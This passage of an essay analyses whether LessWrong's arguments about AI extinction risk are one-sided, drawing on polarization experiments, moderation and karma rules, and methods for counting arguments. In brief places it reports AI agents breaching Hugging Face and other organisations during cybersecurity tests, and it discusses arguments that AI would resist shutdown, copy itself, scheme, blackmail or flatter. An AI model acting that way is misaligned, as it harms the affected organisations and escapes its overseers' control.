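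In a second experiment, groups of three talked more freely for 16 minutes while the experimenter counted how often each student gave an opinion on each issue. The effect of speaking was larger, at 0.29 points per statement, and hearing others' views again had no detectable effect. The researchers also secretly told one member of each group how to treat the other members' arguments. In half the groups, this person was told to reuse them, with remarks like "As Jennifer pointed out earlier", and in the other half to avoid doing so.

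Students became 0.44 points more extreme with each statement when someone reused their arguments, compared with 0.14 points when that person did not. The smaller figure was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). It became significant when the researchers left out one group, whose members had said they knew nothing about the issue at least 30 times in 16 minutes. That seems a fair reason to exclude the group, but the significant result depends on that exclusion.

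Brauer and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that people feel vindicated when others take up their arguments. In the terms of persuasive-arguments theory, an old argument now seems more valid to the person who made it. The researchers suggested that the theory might accommodate their findings if it were expanded to let people be persuaded by their own arguments, but the expanded theory would give up the claim that only new arguments persuade.

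LessWrong contributors often receive this kind of vindication through votes, quotations and replies that build on their comments. Most readers never write anything, however, so repeated expression could explain strong views much better among regular contributors than among silent readers. If contributors hold higher risk estimates than silent readers who joined at the same time and read the same posts, that would be a reason to suspect an effect of repeated expression, though people who are more worried to begin with may also write more.

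### A chat about Donald Trump

The most direct evidence against the idea that arguments must be new to the reader comes from an online discussion. Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb (2017, *Silent minority*) asked participants for their opinion of Donald Trump and gave them three favourable and six unfavourable pieces of information about him. The participants then joined a chat in which most people disliked him. Some chat members worked for the researchers. In one condition they discussed only information the participant had not just read, and in the other only information the participant had.

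Only people in the minority polarized, and only when the chat went over what they had already read. According to persuasive-arguments theory, the chat with new information should have produced more polarization.

One weakness of this test is its subject. By 2017 almost everyone must have heard a great deal about Trump's character, so participants may already have known the information missing from their nine items. In that case, neither condition gave them much new information. Participants who disliked Trump may also have had little room on the scale to dislike him more.

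Neither point explains why minority members became more extreme when the others repeated familiar information. They may have silently argued back and so rehearsed their own side, much as the students in Colorado did aloud. A sceptic on LessWrong who reads the usual case for high risk again might likewise become more sceptical, an effect that a simple count of arguments would not reveal.

### Arguments from people who think differently

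A larger experiment supports a role for novelty, although less strongly than its abstract suggests. Guilbeault, van Loon and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to the Views of Opposing Others with Latent Cognitive Differences*, tested whether people learn more from opponents who think differently from them. They asked 1,000 people with management experience how they would deal with an employee who arrives late and gets little done. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants marked how strongly they preferred offering him support or telling him frankly what was wrong.

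To measure how people thought, the researchers had them pick the words they associated with "leader" from several lists. Each participant then read one argument by somebody who had made the opposite choice, and answered the question again. The computer picked an author whose word associations were either similar to or different from the participant's.

When participants knew nothing about the author, 21% changed sides after reading an argument from someone who thought like them, compared with 31% when the author thought differently (p = 0.01). The researchers attributed the difference to novelty, since people have probably already thought of and dismissed the arguments a like-minded opponent would make.

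They tested that explanation on another 200 people, who rated the opposing arguments for novelty and other qualities and said how likely they would be to change their minds. According to the study's 2023 preprint, they used a separate sample because people who had already changed their minds might rate the argument that persuaded them more generously, and people who had already rated an argument might feel bound to act consistently with the rating.

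Novel arguments were associated with a greater willingness to change (a correlation of 0.35). But similarity in thinking was only weakly related to novelty (−0.06), and novelty accounted for 19% of the effect of different thinking on willingness to change. Participants also never had the chance to revise their decision, and it is easier to report willingness than to act on it.

In some conditions of the main study, participants saw how much their associations overlapped with the author's. Arguments from people who thought differently were then no longer more persuasive, and if anything were less so. After reading someone similar, 32% changed sides, compared with 24% after reading someone different (p < 0.07). LessWrong readers can often tell from a paragraph's vocabulary whether its writer thinks like the regulars, so an outsider's objection might be new to them and still carry little weight.

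Guilbeault and colleagues showed every participant an argument against their own position. On the forums, a worried reader usually meets another reason to worry. The researchers guessed that allies who think differently from a person would also influence them more than allies who think like them, but left this for others to test.

### What each explanation predicts for a forum

The novelty account predicts that a reader's estimate will change quickly at first and then level off as arguments repeat. Suppose that 30 arguments circulate on a forum, 20 for higher risk and ten for lower, and that each post presents one of them at random. Each argument shifts the reader's log-odds by 0.1 toward its side the first time she reads it and by nothing after that. A newcomer starts with a 10% estimate of the risk. After 30 posts she will know 64% of the arguments on average, and her estimate will be about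 17%. It will be 21% after 60 posts and 23% after 120, and reading a thousand more will barely change it.

Real arguments vary in how common and how strong they are, so the real curve would be less smooth. Most of the rise should still come in a member's first months, with little afterwards unless people come up with new arguments.

| What happens | If new arguments drive the shift | If repetition drives it | If social comparison drives it |
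|---|---|---|---|
| A member stays for years and meets no new arguments | Estimate levels off | Estimate keeps rising | Estimate rises to match others', or keeps rising if members try to stay ahead |
| Someone reposts a famous pro-risk argument | Little change | Estimate rises | Estimate rises if the response shows that others are worried |
| A veteran reads a sound anti-risk argument for the first time | Estimate falls, more than another pro-risk post would raise it | Little change from one reading | Little change unless respected members endorse it |
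| A member sees others' estimates without their reasons | Little change, unless he thinks up reasons himself | No change | Estimate moves towards theirs or past them |
| A member writes many comments for his own side | Little change | Estimate becomes more extreme | No change from the writing itself |

The first row is less decisive than it looks, because a newcomer's estimate would also rise quickly and then stop if they simply adopted the community's typical estimate. Separating the two explanations would require newcomers who saw the same estimates but different arguments, or the same arguments but different estimates. If the curve kept climbing without new arguments, that would be strong evidence that the shift doesn't depend on novelty.

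The third row holds only if the forum mostly circulates arguments from one side. A veteran who has read 18 of the 20 pro-risk arguments and three of the ten anti-risk ones is much more likely to learn something from a random anti-risk post than from a random pro-risk one. If he has read nearly everything on both sides, neither kind of post will change his view much. He might also fail to move because he finds the unwelcome argument unconvincing, fairly or not. An experimenter would therefore have to ask him both whether the argument was new and how sound it seemed.

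### Following members over time

No published study could settle which of these predictions is right. The LessWrong census does not track individuals over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does, but forecasts alone do not show which arguments its members knew.

A suitable study would recruit people when they register and question them every three months for about two years, asking for a risk estimate in the same words each time because small changes in wording can shift the median considerably. It would also show members short statements of perhaps 40 arguments, half on each side, and ask which ones they had come across and how convincing they found them. A few of the 40 should be newly invented by the researchers, to detect members who claim to recognize arguments they haven't seen. With members' consent, the researchers could also record which posts those members opened.

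For each three-month interval, the analysis would then estimate something like this:

change in log-odds = a × (new pro-risk − new anti-risk arguments) + b × (repeated pro-risk − repeated anti-risk arguments) + c × (others' estimates seen − own estimate) + d × (comments written for higher − for lower risk) + effect of the date

In this equation, both the estimates and the change are in log-odds. If only new arguments matter, a will be positive and the other three coefficients will be close to zero. Repetition would affect b and d, and comparison would affect c. The laboratory evidence makes it reasonable to guess that all four are positive.

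Reading 40 arguments in a questionnaire could itself change a member's estimates. To limit and test for this effect, the researchers could show each person a random quarter of the list and ask a separate group only for estimates. If the estimates of the group that saw no arguments changed at the same rate, the questionnaire would not explain the change.

Members also choose what to read. Someone who is becoming more worried will look for pro-risk posts, and the data would make it look as if the posts had worried him. The best remedy is to assign some of the reading at random. The researchers could send members a monthly email containing an argument that is new to them, one they have already seen, or a list of other members' estimates without reasons.

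Such a study would have to be large. Nobody has measured how much people's log-odds change between two surveys, but a standard deviation of 0.8 is a reasonable guess for illustration. If that is right, a study with 140 people in each of two groups, about as many altogether as answered the 2024 census, would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.27 in log-odds, which is the difference between estimates of 20% and about 25%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,000 people in each group.

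News events are the main confound. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Members whose estimates rose between June and September may have been responding to these events, whatever else they had read.

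Comparing members who joined at different times would help somewhat to separate the effect of news from that of new arguments. If concern jumped in late July among both members who joined in January and those who joined in June, the news would be the likely cause. If novelty were the cause, concern should rise in each group soon after it joins. But alarming news also brings in new members who are already alarmed. The randomly assigned emails handle this problem better, because the news reaches everyone while the emails differ.

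News can also change how convincing an old argument seems. Forum writers had argued for years that AI systems might break out of their test environments. A member who read this in 2023 and thought it far-fetched might read it again in August 2026 and find it convincing. He had seen the argument before, so in the data he would look like someone persuaded by repetition. The researchers would need to ask in every survey how convincing each argument seemed, and compare the effect of repeated arguments in months with more news and months with less.

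## How arguments for and against high risk get into circulation on the forums

In a laboratory, an experimenter decides how many arguments for each side people hear. On LessWrong, that depends on which arguments get through several steps. Someone has to find the time to work out an argument, a moderator has to approve it if the writer is new, and readers have to vote it up. Later readers then have to stay interested long enough to reach it. The rules for most of these steps are public, but their effect on the balance of arguments is mostly guesswork because nobody has tracked comparable pro-risk and anti-risk arguments through all of them.

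### Who has the time to write

Turning a doubt about AI risk into an essay that answers the obvious replies takes days or weeks, and the people most willing to do that work are those who think the subject matters. Someone who concludes that AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to keep writing about it, and can sometimes find a job doing so at a non-profit or a university. Someone who looks into the question for a weekend and concludes that the danger is slight will usually go back to their own work without posting their reasoning, which may be just as good.

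Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues pointed out a similar imbalance in academic writing in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Critics of the focus on extinction get plenty of space in newspapers and on social media, but the group could find hardly any scholarly work that developed the critics' position rigorously. They named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception. They then reconstructed three popular arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, that the trouble lies in human failings, and that people will have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, so even this attempt to fill the gap came partly from people worried about those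 risks.

The distraction argument is about what deserves attention, so even if it is sound, it gives nobody a reason to lower a risk estimate. Some of the best-known public criticism may therefore be missing from the forums' arguments against high risk simply because it doesn't address how high the risk is.

Money also gives some people a reason to downplay the risk, since AI companies and their investors gain if the public thinks it is small. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published one of the most detailed recent attacks on the case for doom, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on the website of Mechanize, a start-up they founded to automate work. The essay reached the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site with many of the same readers, because one of those readers copied it there. Sceptics with a commercial interest have customers and officials to persuade, and may leave it to volunteers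 to post their arguments where people are most likely to answer them.

Nobody seems to have added up the paid hours spent on arguments for and against high risk. I can only guess roughly, but long, carefully defended forum posts probably lean towards high risk.

### What new writers have to get past

By early 2023, LessWrong's traffic had doubled in a year, and many of the newcomers wanted to talk about AI. The moderators announced tighter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. A member of the team now reads every new user's first post or comment before it appears.

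*[New] Rejected Content Section* gives the standard reasons for rejecting a post. Moderators can reject "101-level" AI content, so a newcomer's post on AI needs good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or some connection to earlier discussion. They can also reject a post that ignores discussion most readers already know, or that attacks a position without making clear who holds it. *New User's Guide to LessWrong* says that the bar is higher for AI than for other subjects, and that newcomers may question common positions but should respond to the existing arguments.

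As written, these rules apply equally to both sides, and they surely keep out plenty of bad writing that argues for high risk. One member who looked through the rejected posts found crackpot theories, long and mediocre stories about AI, and reminders that today's AI is not superintelligent.

Following the rules takes more work for a sceptic, though. A newcomer who agrees with the usual case can cite it and add a point, while one who disagrees has to find that case, learn the standard replies to his objection and answer them. The FAQ on LessWrong encourages people to read for a while before posting, and a moderator's draft message to rejected writers put the core readings at over half a million words, or about 33 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Newcomers can start with a selection of 50 essays, and nobody checks whether they have read the rest, but few people will spend even a weekend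 reading about a danger they think is imaginary.

The reading that a moderator recommended on AI leans the same way. It consisted of:

- an introduction to superintelligence by Scott Alexander
- the idea that an intelligent system could have almost any goal
- the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown
- Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster
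- a response to that list by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of it but takes the risk seriously

Nothing on the list makes the case that the risk is small.

The moderators acknowledged the danger in their announcement, conceding that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and mentioning groupthink, but they also said that much of the criticism they received repeated earlier points. One commenter sensibly distinguished challenging a basic assumption, which he welcomed, from being the latest of a dozen people to suggest unplugging the computer. But people who have heard an objection many times tend to think someone has answered it, whether or not the answer was good.

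The moderators put what they reject in a public log, usually with a reason, so that others can check their judgement. Anyone who suspects that they reject sceptics more readily than believers can count the rejections on each side.

One moderator also proposed limiting new users by default to one comment a day and one post a week. This would most restrict someone with ten people to answer, and on a forum that leans towards high estimates of risk, that person is likely to be a sceptic.

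### Whose votes count

Votes on LessWrong add up to a score called karma, which helps determine how prominently the site shows a post or comment. Members also gain karma from votes on what they write, and their own votes count for more as their karma grows. According to the table by jimrandomh and other contributors to the site's documentation, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a member with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a member casts by holding the button down, is worth 1 to 16 points, reaching 8 at 5,000 karma and 16 at 500,000.

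Suppose 20 members with about 200 karma each like a sceptical post and give it ordinary upvotes, while five veterans with 5,000 karma each dislike it and cast strong downvotes. Four out of five voters liked the post, but the votes total −20.

Veterans owe this influence to earlier votes. If the members who cast those votes leaned towards high risk, writers who shared their view will have collected more karma and now have a larger say in what others see. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* argues more broadly that weighted voting leads everyone to assume the big names are right, and that this would be harmful even if they nearly always were.

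One of the site's builders has defended weighted votes, which he thinks have helped on average. When all votes count equally, a post that becomes popular elsewhere can attract enough newcomers to outvote the regulars in an afternoon. On AI, those newcomers could be on either side, so weighted voting can help veterans outvote an influx of alarmed newspaper readers as well as vote down a sceptic.

The people who vote on AI posts are also self-selected. Each reader can promote, demote or hide posts by topic, and in the 2023 discussion one reader said he had hidden AI completely. If members who find the subject overblown often do the same, the votes on AI posts will come mostly from members who don't find it overblown.

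The site lets readers rate a comment separately for quality and agreement, so they can vote it up because others should see it and also mark it as wrong. The agreement score affects neither the writer's karma nor the order of the comments, so a well-argued but unpopular objection can stay near the top. According to the guide, posts have only one score, which combines quality and agreement.

When the team tested the second scale, one member objected that he preferred to let agreement influence his main vote, because he most wanted other people to read what he thought was true. If most voters lean one way, this honest way of voting fills the top of the page with arguments for their side, even if no one tries to suppress the rest.

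### What stays in view

A post's ranking decays with age, so most posts soon disappear from the front page. In the annual review, members vote on which older posts have held up best, and the site features the top 50 or so for a year. A post from 2023 first became eligible at the end of 2024. Moderators also feature posts at the top of the home page, including old ones, and one newcomer replied to a post there without realizing it was four years old.

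The delay ought to help, because an argument that looked clever in its first week but wrong a year later is unlikely to win, whichever side it favours. But established members have the most influence here too. The first review covered posts from 2018, and the team planned to have users with at least 1,000 karma rate them.

If the site's featured posts favored one side, that would probably matter more than the same bias among ordinary posts. Newcomers have heard the fewest arguments, and featured posts are the ones they are most likely to open.

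### Readers who leave partway

Readers also decide how much of a case to hear. In a blog post, the economist Philip Trammell worked out how this could affect a community's opinions. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted the post at length on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*

In Trammell's model, people hear a surprising claim and a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the arguments too weak leave. The others stay, raise their remaining objections, and hear a second round in reply. This repeats until there are no more rounds of arguments. Each listener judges an argument's strength with some random error but no bias.

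Suppose that 1,000 people start on a five-round case for high AI risk, and that 80% of those who hear any given round accept it:

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

At the end, 410 people have heard the whole case and 80% of them believe it, so anyone who asks well-informed people will find that most accept it. But only 328 of the original 1,000 people accept the case, and the other 672 rejected it at some point.

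Each sceptic's objection also looks weak. If the argument in the third round is that an AI would resist shutdown, 128 of the 640 people who hear it leave and the other 512 are convinced. The proportion is the same in every round. Believers can therefore truthfully say of any sceptic that four in five people who heard the argument he or she rejected found it convincing. No single objection has majority support, even though most people reject the conclusion.

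How much this should worry the believers depends on whether the rounds are links in a chain or separate arguments for the same conclusion. If they are links, a person who rejects one has to reject the conclusion. The total would then still be 328 if all 1,000 people listened to the end, provided that accepting one link makes nobody more likely to accept another. About 410 people would reject exactly one link and accept the other four. If the rounds are separate arguments, someone unmoved by the first might have been persuaded by the fourth, so the early leavers missed evidence that could have changed their minds.

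The model also treats acceptance as all or nothing. But a reader who thinks each link is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at 33% and has no particular reason to leave. Charlie Steiner commented on the post that it was more plausible that people sample all the arguments at different rates and eventually get fed up with the whole subject, though he did not think this would change the result much.

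The model and the moderators' rules together suggest a further loss of anti-risk arguments. People who leave in the first two rounds, as 360 of the 672 sceptics did in the example, don't know the replies from later rounds. If one of them writes up his objection, it probably won't address earlier discussion, and a moderator can fairly reject it for that reason.

A weak early step in a case can shield later steps from criticism, as the forum user 1a3orn pointed out in an exchange that Noosphere89 reproduced. 1a3orn compared this to email fraud, where an absurd opening story drives away everyone except the people likely to fall for the rest. In the example, suppose the first round persuades only 20% of listeners and the others still persuade 80%. Then 118 people leave in rounds two to five, compared with 472 when the first round also persuaded 80%. The ratio of believers to late leavers is unchanged.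 But if one late leaver in 100 ever writes a post, the forum would get about one informed objection to the later steps instead of nearly five, leaving most of those steps with no published objection.

1a3orn added that an abrasive leader has a similar effect, because fewer people read him closely enough to refute him. Belief systems with these features tend to survive whether or not anyone plans it.

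### Whether the critics understood the arguments

Raemon, one of LessWrong's moderators, thought Trammell's model encouraged people to count critics when they should examine the critics' arguments. Raemon had once held back from accepting the arguments for AI risk because they were complicated, and a clever person might have made a false conclusion sound convincing. Raemon's mind changed over about four years, partly because the replies, including those of the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing sceptic, did not seem to understand or address the main points. Raemon has since seen critics address most of those points, but none who showed that AI was not extremely risky, though some offered perspectives that might change how to respond to the problem.

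Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments it attacks, but replied that arguments alone can provide only limited evidence because this kind of selection is usually strong and hard to remove.

The five-round example shows why Raemon's experience is hard to interpret. All 328 believers accepted every step, so they will think every sceptic made a mistake somewhere, whether or not the case is sound. An outsider can check the text to see whether a critic attacked a claim that nobody made. But if the critic understood a premise and found it implausible, the complaint that he engaged badly may only restate the disagreement. Raemon's evidence is therefore good to the extent that the critics misdescribed what they were criticising.

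Outsiders also cannot settle the matter by counting how many people hold each view. Noosphere89 observed that in some fields a few people are so much more able than the rest that a small group with an extreme view may be ahead of everyone else. From the outside, such a group looks the same as one misled by a selection effect.

### Arguments too dangerous to publish

Some arguments for high risk may also be missing from the forums. One writer on AI discussion has claimed that some of the best arguments for a high risk estimate would involve showing how easily someone could build a deadly system, including which problems to solve and how to combine the solutions. A responsible person who knew such an argument would keep it private. The public case for high risk would then be weaker than the full case, and people who rely on public discussion would underestimate the risk.

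Readers can't check how many arguments are being kept secret, and anyone can claim to have secret evidence whether or not it exists. The claim is more plausible for some questions than for others. An argument that dangerous AI could arrive soon might well amount to a recipe for building it, while an argument that AI systems would turn against people usually wouldn't help anyone build one. Commercial secrecy could hide evidence against high risk, since a company that found a reliable way to control its models might not want to tell its competitors.

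A person who withholds an argument may still announce the high risk estimate it led to, and Burnstein and Vinokur's 1975 experiment suggests that seeing the estimate alone can prompt readers to look for reasons behind it.

### Sceptics who did publish

Many arguments against high risk have appeared on the forums, and the forums' stated norms encourage them. The official advice is to upvote whatever one wants to see more of, which can include good arguments for conclusions one rejects. Members sometimes follow this advice. The post that quoted Trammell, which suggests that the forum's confidence may come from who stays to listen, had 46 karma soon after it appeared.

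In 2022 Katja Grace, who runs polls of AI researchers, published a long list of gaps in the standard case for extinction risk from AI. She questioned whether useful AI systems would pursue goals single-mindedly, whether goals slightly different from ours would be disastrous, and whether superior intelligence would be enough to take over the world. She added that similar reasoning would seem to make large companies an extinction risk too, since they are more capable than any individual and don't share all of humanity's values.

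In 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenged the argument that AI systems are likely to scheme against their makers because far more of the goals a system could have would lead it to scheme than not. They replied that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks merely memorise their training data, since far more possible networks do that than learn general patterns. Real networks generalise well, so the counting must go wrong somewhere.

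Writers like these resemble the 82 people in the example who heard all five rounds and still said no. They know the literature, so the rule about earlier discussion does not stop them. Far more of the sceptical posts on the forums probably come from people like them than from people like the 200 who left after the first round.

Logan Zoellner's *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* opens by warning that the post will not be popular. Zoellner counts long lists of claims, such as Yudkowsky's, as bad arguments and ignores them, because anyone could write an equally long list of reasons for optimism. He calls an argument weak if it rests only on the idea that advanced AI will be powerful and powerful things are unpredictable. Starting from a prediction market's 13%, he gives all the weak arguments together one bit of evidence and arrives at 30%. One bit doubles the odds, so his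 method should give 23%.

Zoellner had asked people not to dispute his starting figure, but several did. Their objection was reasonable, because if the evidence is as weak as he thinks, the starting figure largely determines the answer. One commenter agreed that the arguments for doom were incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival and therefore started near 50%. Another objected to his demand for arguments of a sentence or two, since the length of an argument depends on how much the listener already knows. Others pointed out that his own range of 2–20% was hardly low, and one called a risk of that size the most important thing in the world. A persistent critic of the forum thought Zoellner was right, though not quite for the reasons he gave.

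Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book compares AI training to the evolution of humans, who ended up with tastes that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues think learning in a human brain is a better comparison, because training adjusts an AI system's connections directly while evolution can only adjust genes. Learning can instil specific values in people, since those raised to think that lending at interest is wrong generally do think so. They also argue that the misbehaviour the book cites, such as blackmail and flattery, is recognisably human and does not suggest alien motives. Their main complaint is that the theory yields no predictions that anyone could test on today's systems.

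A reader who posted one of the first replies on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to a LessWrong page on "logical rudeness" and remarked that Yudkowsky had anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence. In Trammell's terms, the believer already had the next round of arguments ready. Another reader argued that some dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were much more capable, so its absence now proved little. A third thought alien motives were irrelevant, because even a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous.

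Replies show how the most engaged readers reacted, but little about the far larger number who read without replying. Later readers who find the essay on the forum see each objection alongside an answer, which should reduce the objection's effect if the answer seems sound. Counting prompt replies would show whether sceptics answer pro-risk posts as quickly.

Barnett and colleagues also complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to respond to. Moderators may reject a newcomer's post if it doesn't say whose position it attacks, but if it addresses one version of the case, people who hold another can say that it missed theirs. In 2026, for example, a blogger posted to LessWrong an annotated list of sceptical writing directed against the claim that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. One commenter replied that most worried people would agree that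 doom is not inevitable and still think it likely. Another objected that Yudkowsky does expect everyone on Earth to die, and that it was unfair to answer a rebuttal of certain extinction by retreating to a weaker claim.

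## How to measure whether a forum's arguments are one-sided

Nobody seems to have published a count of the arguments for and against high AI risk on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The sites' moderation and voting rules give some reason to expect a lean towards high risk, but only a count could show whether there is one and how large it is. Counting is hard because "more arguments for high risk" can mean at least four things, and a forum can lean towards high risk by one measure and towards low risk by another.

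### Four things to count

A researcher could count distinct arguments, counting each reason once however often people repeat it. They could count mentions, the number of times people make those arguments. They could count exposures, the number of times readers encounter those arguments, so that a mention in a post with 5,000 readers weighs a hundred times as much as one in a post with 50. Or they could count the arguments that are new to a particular reader.

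A balance index puts all four on the same scale. If P is the number of pro-risk arguments and C the number of anti-risk arguments, then

B = (P − C)/(P + C)

The index is 0 if the two sides have the same number of arguments, 1 if every argument is pro-risk and −1 if every argument is anti-risk. A value of 0.5 means there are three pro-risk arguments for each anti-risk one.

Suppose a forum has 24 pro-risk and 16 anti-risk arguments. In a year, members mention each pro-risk argument ten times and each anti-risk argument five times. A pro-risk mention reaches 500 readers on average and an anti-risk mention reaches 250. One long-standing member knows 22 of the pro-risk arguments and 6 of the anti-risk ones.

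| What the researcher counts | Pro-risk | Anti-risk | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct arguments | 24 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Mentions in a year | 240 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Exposures in a year | 120,000 | 20,000 | 0.71 |
| Arguments new to the long-standing member | 2 | 10 | −0.67 |

A critic of this forum could truthfully quote 0.71 and a defender 0.20. Persuasive-arguments theory is mainly about the last row, but an argument can change the member's mind only if he sees it. If all the arguments on a side get equal exposure, 10,000 of the year's pro-risk exposures and 12,500 of the anti-risk ones would be to arguments he doesn't know, which gives a nearly balanced index of −0.11. In practice, he has probably missed the arguments that rarely come up, so he would see new arguments from either side less often than these figures imply.

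A newcomer to the same forum knows none of the 40 arguments, so the lopsidedness of his early reading is about 0.71. The forum could therefore raise newcomers' risk estimates quickly while barely changing veterans'.

### Which posts to include

Using a site's topic tags to find posts about AI risk can miss skeptical arguments, because a writer who thinks the danger is imaginary may file a post under economics or machine learning. One research team used tags to collect the 901 LessWrong posts on AI risk and alignment from late 2021 to late 2023.

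The team also collected 12,768 comments, about 14 per post. Many objections appear only in comments, so counting posts alone would probably make the forum look more one-sided than it is. If few readers scroll down to the comments, though, giving them the same weight as posts would make it look less one-sided than it is. A researcher who combines the two sites also has to remove the copies of Alignment Forum posts.

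Exposures are the hardest of the four to measure. One public copy of LessWrong's posts gives their text, author and date but no votes or comments. The team found votes, comment counts and authors' karma on the site itself, but their data did not include readership. Lightcone Infrastructure would presumably have to supply readership data.

Karma is an imperfect measure of how many people read a post. It partly reflects what voters agree with, and veterans' votes count for more, so a post could have high karma and few readers.

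A sample of this month's posts may also miss most of what someone who joined this month has read, such as Yudkowsky's early essays and older posts that moderators feature.

### Splitting posts into arguments

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, show that the result depends heavily on what is counted. They used language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Each chain consists of a conclusion and its supporting premises.

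One of their comparisons is between LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun concludes, by three separate routes with 15 premises in all, that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes, in a single nested argument with eight premises, that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. B is 0 if a researcher counts conclusions, −0.5 if they count routes (Yampolskiy's one against LeCun's three), and about −0.3 if they count premises (eight against 15).

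The number of arguments counted can vary even when the unit is fixed. One version of the system extracted 109 chains from summaries of 30 interviews, and a later version extracted 200 from the same summaries. This doesn't affect the balance index if both sides' totals grow in proportion, but it makes the index misleading if one side's reasoning is easier to split into separate arguments.

One of the students had listed growing inequality as a separate conclusion of an interview with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, but the later version made it a premise of another conclusion. The student did not count this as an error because two people might differ in the same way.

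Writers also leave out parts of their arguments. In the podcast study, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The share may be higher on a forum whose regulars have read the same essays. On LessWrong, "instrumental convergence" can stand for the argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Only readers who know the term or follow the link get that argument, so it would make sense to count a comment that uses it as an exposure only for them.

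### Which way an argument points

Much of the writing on these forums assumes that AI is dangerous without arguing for it. For example, a post that proposes a way to detect deception in language models gives no reason to think that deception will lead to catastrophe. Suppose that, out of 100 posts, 60 are technical work of this kind, 25 argue for high risk and 15 argue against it. The index is 0.25 if a coder counts only the posts that argue for or against high risk, and 0.70 if the coder also counts the technical posts as pro-risk.

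Persuasive-arguments theory gives a reason to leave out the technical posts, because they contain no argument that could persuade anyone. But these posts may still influence readers through social comparison, by showing that many clever people take the danger seriously enough to work on it, so the coder should record them separately instead of discarding them.

Rebuttals cause the opposite problem, because a fair-minded sceptic explains an argument before answering it. Suppose ten sceptical posts each restate one pro-risk argument and answer it, while ten pro-risk posts each make one argument and mention no objections. A simple tally gives 20 pro-risk mentions and ten anti-risk ones, so the index is 0.33 even though each side wrote ten posts.

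A coder can record whether the writer endorses an argument or only reports it. Reported arguments still belong in a count of the arguments readers see, since a newcomer may first learn the case for AI risk from someone who rejects it.

An argument's direction can also differ from its author's opinion. Christiano is worried about AI risk, but his objections to Yudkowsky's list are arguments for a lower risk. A researcher who sorted posts by their authors' risk estimates would wrongly count them as arguments for high risk.

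Arguments about timelines, meaning how soon very capable AI will arrive, are harder to classify. The claim that it will arrive by 2030 usually raises risk estimates because it leaves less time to make the systems safe, but it doesn't address whether they would turn on people. The claim that it is a century away lowers the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 but may leave the eventual chance unchanged. Excluding timelines would be a mistake, because the most common optimistic argument in the podcast study was that no credible path to superintelligence exists in the near term. The researchers could report the index with and without timelines, or ask readers whether a given timeline argument raises or lowers their own estimate.

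Some statements are optimistic about one AI risk and pessimistic about another. The robotics researcher Sergey Levine said on the podcast that current AI risks come more from poorly optimised systems and human misuse than from systems that are too capable. Koçak and colleagues class this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems. Of the 1,047 conclusions they assigned to more than one topic, 174 changed direction between topics. Coders therefore have to ask specifically whether an argument, if sound, makes extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI more likely.

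Conclusions with opposite labels do not always contradict each other. The podcast study compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the models judged that one person could not hold both conclusions. In the other 18%, they judged the two compatible.

### Deciding when two arguments are the same

A count of distinct arguments needs a rule for duplicates. One option is to treat two passages as the same argument if a single reply would answer both, but the result can depend on the reply. Denying that AI systems will have lasting goals answers both "an AI would resist being switched off" and "an AI would copy itself to avoid deletion", while doubting that an AI could copy itself answers only the second. Coders need to settle such cases in advance and treat both sides alike.

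Koçak and colleagues used a related test. They had the models find the points on which two speakers clashed, then check whether each disagreement would disappear if the speakers settled another. LeCun and Yampolskiy clashed on seven points, but four of them depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which left three independent disagreements.

Coders who read hundreds of pro-risk posts and a few dozen anti-risk ones will know the pro-risk arguments better. They may then draw finer distinctions among those arguments, which would raise the pro-risk count, or more readily recognize a familiar argument in new words, which would lower it. One precaution is to shuffle arguments from both sides together before anyone merges duplicates.

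### Checking the coders

Two or more people should code the same posts independently, but the percentage on which they agree is a poor test if the forum is lopsided. Suppose nine in ten arguments are pro-risk, and two lazy coders label arguments at random in that proportion. They will agree 82% of the time without having read anything. The usual correction is the kappa statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

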